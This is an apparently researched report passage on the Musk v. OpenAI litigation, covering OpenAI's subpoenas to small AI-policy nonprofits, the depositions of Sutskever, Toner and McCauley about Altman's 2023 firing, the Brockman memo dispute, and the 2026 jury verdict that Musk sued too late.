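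Kwon later said OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, and that deputies often serve papers as a part-time job. He also said someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit should not have surprised him. Kwon was repeating what others had told him about the call, and his claim conflicts with Calvin's account.

Calvin objected mainly to OpenAI's request for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He wrote that OpenAI could arguably have acted in good faith if it had only asked Encode, at Encode's office, about its funders and any contact with Musk.

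Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law is*, that Encode refused to hand over any documents and told OpenAI it had no funding from Musk. He said OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, lawyers for both sides had civil exchanges in which Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. Both accounts can be true if those exchanges came before Encode's formal objection.

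A lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, so Calvin overstated the point when he wrote that OpenAI had no legal right to ask for the documents. But once Encode had objected, OpenAI needed a court order to get them. Neither Calvin nor Kwon mentioned OpenAI seeking one. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote on 10 October, adding that most of the company's questions remained unanswered.

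Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved the nonprofit thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He kept quiet about the details for two months because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from SB 53, which Newsom signed at the end of September. He published his account on 10 October, partly in response to a post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who said the company had "worked to improve" the bill.

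Calvin and Kwon gave different accounts of OpenAI's role in SB 53. While the bill was being negotiated, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office asking California to treat developers as already compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments on "harmonization with other standards". Under either account, OpenAI had a stake in the bill when it demanded the private communications of one of the bill's advocates.

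### Tyler Johnston and The Midas Project

Johnston was travelling in California when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for The Midas Project.

Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk. His group, Midas, had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, and he joked that if Musk was funding it, Musk was being "very thrifty about it". OpenAI also asked for all of the group's funding sources and for its documents on OpenAI's governance, any change to OpenAI's structure and possible investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. Johnston said that in practice this meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee that Midas had talked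 to about the restructuring.

Some of those people had spoken in confidence. The source material for *The OpenAI Files* included private conversations with former OpenAI employees, and the group's records of the open letter contained signatories' personal details. If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which former staff had talked to a critic.

Johnston found a lawyer and discussed the requests with other recipients. Lawyers told him that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. By October he had avoided handing over the full range of documents.

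Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance. He told Field that every insurer he approached turned him down and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore attributes the refusals to news coverage of the group's involvement in the lawsuit. This is Johnston's own account, but it is believable because insurers avoid customers who may already be in a dispute, and they would have refused him whether or not OpenAI intended it.

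### Kwon's defence and Musk's money

Kwon wrote that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode partly because it was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it strange for an AI safety group to side with Musk, and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He described subpoenas as a routine way to gather facts and said a group that joins a lawsuit should expect one.

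Encode, however, had only filed a brief on one legal question and was not a party to the lawsuit. Page said that nonprofits do this all the time and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, called scepticism about the restructuring the majority view among people worried about AI safety.

In a second statement, Kwon defended the other subpoenas. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that some of them, like The Midas Project, were "suddenly newly formed". Johnston answered that his group was 19 months old. That puts its founding at about March 2024, soon after Musk's first lawsuit and five months before the federal one, so Kwon had a point about the timing, but little else supported his claim. According to Page, Midas, Ekō and LASST had filed no briefs in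 the case, and all three had publicly criticised Musk. Johnston said his group had written that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

Kwon also answered the complaint that OpenAI had asked for "all" documents on SB 53. He said lawyers normally start with broad language and narrow it through objections and negotiation. That is common between companies with large legal teams, but a small nonprofit must find a lawyer before it can negotiate.

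The Future of Life Institute, one of the seven, had certainly received money from Musk. He gave it $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, and both sides announced the gift at the time. OpenAI therefore had a better reason to question the institute than most of the others. But Musk made the gift more than a decade earlier, eleven months before OpenAI launched, so it is weak evidence that he was directing the institute's work on the restructuring in 2025. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the subpoenas "quite broad" in his statement to Field.

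The others denied a connection to Musk or had no known one. Calvin said that Encode had never taken Musk's money or spoken to him, and Johnston said the same of Midas. Representatives of the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that they had no financial or other relationship with Musk. OpenAI did not have to accept this denial, but it could have tested it at much less cost by asking the foundation a short question.

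In CANI's case, OpenAI had noticed that the chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the elderly couple behind the company said that the street was once called Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it.

### The charge of intimidation

Some of the public criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity on 10 October that "this doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public and engage constructively on bills like SB 53. He compared the episode to OpenAI's earlier crisis over non-disparagement agreements, which had restricted what former staff could say about the company. He concluded that OpenAI could lose people's trust if it even seemed to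 be targeting "the little guy". He did not claim to know why OpenAI's lawyers had written the requests as they did.

Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after Altman's return in 2023, praised some of its safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would matter to the lawsuit, especially when the supposed links were so speculative. He was stricter than Page, who thought the counterclaims made some questions about Musk legitimate. Grimmelmann also said that a nonprofit would face large legal bills whether it searched its records or asked a court to cancel the subpoena, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay them. He thought such requests might suit a fight between two giant companies but were "really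 oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

The subpoenas' text and dates show that OpenAI's requests were broad and reached Encode while SB 53 was still under negotiation. Several recipients have described the burden. OpenAI's motive can only be inferred, but it is reasonable to suspect intimidation because OpenAI demanded communications about SB 53 and subpoenaed Calvin and Johnston separately, particularly since it could have asked a few narrow questions about Musk instead.

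Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he thought there might be a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. He was not sure that was any better. Kwon instead defended the subpoenas as routine. OpenAI apparently did not pursue Encode's documents in court, which fits either explanation. It could have kept fighting if it was bent on punishing Encode, and it would have asked a judge for the evidence if it badly needed it.

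Calvin cited a magistrate judge's August rebuke of OpenAI over the scope of its discovery. The judge was addressing discovery about the bid and Musk's past plans for OpenAI, not ruling on whether the nonprofits had to comply.

The attorneys general approved the restructuring in October, with conditions. Neither The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026 nor Landymore in a later article reported that OpenAI had withdrawn a subpoena, that a judge had ruled on one, or that anyone had found evidence of coordination with Musk. Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment who had served on OpenAI's nonprofit advisory commission, told The Chronicle that the subpoenas were "distressing".

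The Eyes on OpenAI coalition kept campaigning and planned to press the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit was now known, to diversify its assets. One of its members, PICO California, was due to receive a $450,000 grant from the foundation. PICO's director said the money came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that the group would stay active in the coalition.

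## The depositions and what became of the testimony

In 2025, while OpenAI was seeking its critics' files, lawyers in the case deposed Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, along with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. They also deposed Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman. Partial transcripts of all seven depositions became public in January 2026, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026).

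Sutskever testified on 1 October, but the other dates are less certain. Musk was due to testify in the week of 22 September, and OpenAI was preparing that month to depose Zilis and Birchall. Heath does not name Musk, Zilis or Birchall among the witnesses whose transcripts became public.

Musk's side told the court that process servers and investigators had tried 11 times to hand Murati a subpoena in person, the usual method, and that she and her security staff had "stonewalled" them. Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*, reported on 10 October that the magistrate judge had let Musk send the subpoena by Federal Express. Murati must therefore have testified in the last months of the year.

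### Sutskever and the Altman memo

Sutskever's deposition was the first to attract wide attention. A plain-text copy of the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* on the discussion forum LessWrong has excerpts from 27 pages, the first numbered 128 and the last 353, so most of the day's testimony is missing. Reports of the transcript's length may differ because some count the public pages and others use the last page number.

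Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Sutskever about his 52-page 2023 memo on Altman. Sutskever said he had been discussing Altman with three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

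Sutskever sent the memo only to those three because he was holding the discussions only with them. He did not send it to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. Sutskever answered "Termination" when Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate.

Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, then asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he had not asked Lightcap about it. He also took Murati's word that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman,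 without checking with Brockman. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

The memo's main safety allegation had the same source. The allegation was that Altman had lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's view on sending GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, to the deployment safety board. The board was a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position.

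Some of the memo came from his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He knew first-hand what Altman had told him, though presumably not what he had told Pachocki. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI executive, to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. But he did not know exactly what conditions Amodei had set.

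The memo suggested people the directors might question. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had questioned them and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people it named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He called the process that led to the firing rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He now thought that second-hand knowledge could be useful, but that it was "an invitation for further investigation".

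These answers weaken the memo as an investigation without showing that it was wrong. A screenshot of Altman's messages is evidence of what he wrote, whoever supplied it. But Murati had chosen much of the material, and Sutskever was not a neutral reader. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left in 2024, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties give little reason to distrust his criticism of Altman, but more reason to be cautious about his testimony that helped OpenAI.

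### The talks with Anthropic

One such passage concerned Anthropic, the competitor that Amodei had founded with his sister Daniela and others after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's firing, the board considered a proposal to merge the two companies, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. He learned of it from Toner on a board call and did not know whether she or Anthropic had initiated contact.

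He was on the next call, with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis. He recalled that they were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended quickly. He said that he had been "very unhappy" about the proposal and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

Toner publicly disputed this in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute. She wrote that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic, and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors had supported a merger. Her post was not sworn testimony, but she had been on the board during the talks, and Sutskever was recalling them almost two years later. Marketing AI Institute also wrote that Sutskever had said Toner suggested the merger, which goes further than his testimony.

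Eddy's questions implied that Toner had favoured Anthropic, a competitor. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and its connection to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. She also raised an October 2023 article by Toner, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic and thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He said he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board. None of this shows that Toner voted against Altman to help Anthropic.

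### The Brockman memo

Sutskever also disclosed that he had written a similar memo criticising Brockman, and that his lawyers had a copy. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to say who else had one. She let him say that he had a stake in OpenAI, but stopped him from saying how large it was. Molo argued that the amount mattered because it could reveal bias.

Molo refused to treat the deposition as finished. Agnolucci replied that Musk's lawyers had known about the Brockman memo and had never asked for it. By 17 October, Hixson had sided with Musk and ordered Sutskever to hand over the memo and sit for a second deposition about his stake. Hixson wrote that the public had known only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's side could not have known a copy survived. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) quotes his reasoning but wrongly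 describes Brockman as the memo's author.

Sutskever then tried to limit his testimony at the second deposition and set conditions on handing over the memo. Musk asked for contempt proceedings, which can lead to penalties for disobeying a court. Hixson refused on 29 October, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025). Calcalist reported that he refused because his order had set no firm deadline, and that he then set a deadline of 5 November unless Gonzalez Rogers paused the order.

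On 31 October she upheld the order, finding that Hixson "did not act contrary to law" in compelling Sutskever to produce the memo, which she said OpenAI's board had reviewed before firing Altman. Her ruling, reported in MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025), linked the memo to Altman's dismissal even though it was about Brockman. She also told Sutskever to "exercise more restraint", objecting that he was contesting a magistrate judge's order while federal courts worked unpaid (Koenig, *'Exercise More Restraint,' Judge Tells OpenAI Co-Founder*, 2025).

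By January 2026 Sutskever had produced two memos to OpenAI in the Musk case, according to *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), a letter from news and class plaintiffs suing the company over copyright. An estimate of his vested stake, about $4 billion in November 2023, also emerged that month from text messages. Lightcap had told Altman and Nadella at the time that buying out employees' shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's holding or $29 billion with it.

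### Accounts of the firing

Toner's account broadly matches Sutskever's. In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), she said the directors had acted not on a single cause but on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she said the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns.

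McCauley was more specific. A lawyer put six matters to her, and she agreed that each had contributed. Three concerned the safety review of new models: Altman's assurance that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, his failure to disclose a GPT-4 test in India conducted without the joint board's review, and his claim that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. The others were his delay in adding an AI safety expert to OpenAI's own board, his failure to tell the directors before releasing ChatGPT, and a false report that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave.

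Toner gave a fuller account of the dispute over new directors in deposition excerpts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI had considered four AI safety specialists: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed that Altman had stalled and contributed significantly to the deadlock. She recalled that he generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. He also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to return to OpenAI's board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and Altman did not make the donation.

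Toner also described an attempt in April 2023 to remove D'Angelo. Altman told the board that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest because his company, Quora, offered a product that used competitors' language models. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own advanced models would disqualify someone, and Quora was not doing that. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner inferred, from emails and a phone call in which she had taken part, that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

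Toner's and McCauley's accounts of safety oversight agree most closely on what Altman told the board and whom he wanted on it, which both could testify to directly. Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation has weaker support. McCauley said the directors had seen "screenshots to that effect", and Sutskever got the screenshots for that part of his memo from Murati, so the two sworn accounts probably depend on the same source.

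Robertson and Lopatto found Toner's account of the firing similar to Murati's, so Murati's testimony apparently supported the general complaint about Altman's candour. But the similarity does not establish what Altman told Murati about Kwon and the safety review.

Altman also testified about his outside investments, another of the directors' concerns. Toner said the directors had discovered that he owned OpenAI's venture fund for startups while serving as a director who was supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Altman testified that OpenAI had done business with companies he had backed, including Reddit, and intended to do business with Helion, a fusion company, "if the technology works". He said a conflicts committee kept track of such investments. His answer about the committee does not address Toner's complaint that he had not told the directors about the fund.

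The witnesses also disagreed about Altman's return. McCauley doubted that Bret Taylor, who joined the new board and later became its chair, could be impartial about Altman. She recalled Taylor telling D'Angelo in an earlier interview that he had known Altman for a very long time. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt Taylor's independence, though he said he had been too removed from the new board's investigation of the firing to judge it.

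A more basic disagreement was about the nonprofit's mission. The board had the power to put safety before the business, and it now had to decide whether to let the company fail. Sutskever recalled OpenAI's executives warning that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that moment was "definitely" no. He withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

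### Brockman's journal

The January release of thousands of pages came as Gonzalez Rogers was deciding whether the case needed a trial. At a hearing on 7 January she said there was "plenty of evidence" for a jury to consider, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

In an entry in his private journal, Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" At his deposition, he explained that he had been thinking about what reward would motivate him if OpenAI created a for-profit company. He said the mission was his primary motive, but the money "definitely mattered" as a secondary one. He acknowledged that his net worth had since passed $1 billion on paper.

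The entry is good evidence of Brockman's motives because he wrote it for himself, before the lawsuit. It supports Musk's allegation that OpenAI's leaders wanted to enrich themselves. But it does not establish that Brockman made the commitment Musk accused him of breaking, because a person can hope to become rich without having promised a donor anything.

Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement soon asked for the journal too. OpenAI called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy" in February. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang still ordered the company to produce the journal, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. The copyright plaintiffs had also sought Sutskever's two memos and transcripts of OpenAI witnesses' depositions in the Musk case. The judge ordered OpenAI to hand over deposition transcripts, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI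 to produce depositions*.

### The testimony at trial

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep the jury from hearing deposition testimony by Toner and McCauley about two articles. One was a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report on the firing, which Musk's side had quoted to McCauley. The other was a 2024 article on AI regulation that the two women had written for *The Economist*.

In a March 2026 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge excluded the testimony that quoted or responded to the *Journal* report. She ruled that the report was hearsay because none of the trial witnesses had written it, and she refused to let Musk bring it in through a "backdoor". She allowed the questions about the *Economist* article because the women could testify about their own statements. She also described Musk's relationship with Zilis as "highly relevant" to Zilis's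 credibility and to her role as a go-between.

The judge also allowed Stuart Russell, Musk's expert on AI safety, to explain AI's risks and companies' incentives to pursue it despite them. But she excluded his opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic, partly because it relied on extinction probabilities he had taken from others and did not adopt himself.

The jury watched Toner's deposition on video. It was expected to last about an hour, and Gonzalez Rogers warned jurors that she would stop it and make them stand and stretch if they fell asleep (Lopatto, 2026, *OpenAI*). Murati's deposition featured in the trial's second week (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

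Sutskever testified in person on 11 May and confirmed the memo's main charges. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence. In his deposition, he had said only that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had collected screenshots after the directors asked. He also told the jury that he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time", so she was more than a neutral source of documents.

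Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility when he took the stand, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the jury that Musk had wanted his own children to inherit control of OpenAI. Altman also confirmed that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

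### The verdict

The nine jurors took about two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

The time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates fell in August 2021 and August 2022. He argued that he did not grasp the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. Testimony about Altman's firing in November 2023 could do little to help him on this point, because it concerned events after both dates.

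The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Altman had misled his board, whether Brockman had put money before the mission, or whether either man had broken a promise to Musk.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he intended to appeal, but not that he had filed a notice of appeal.
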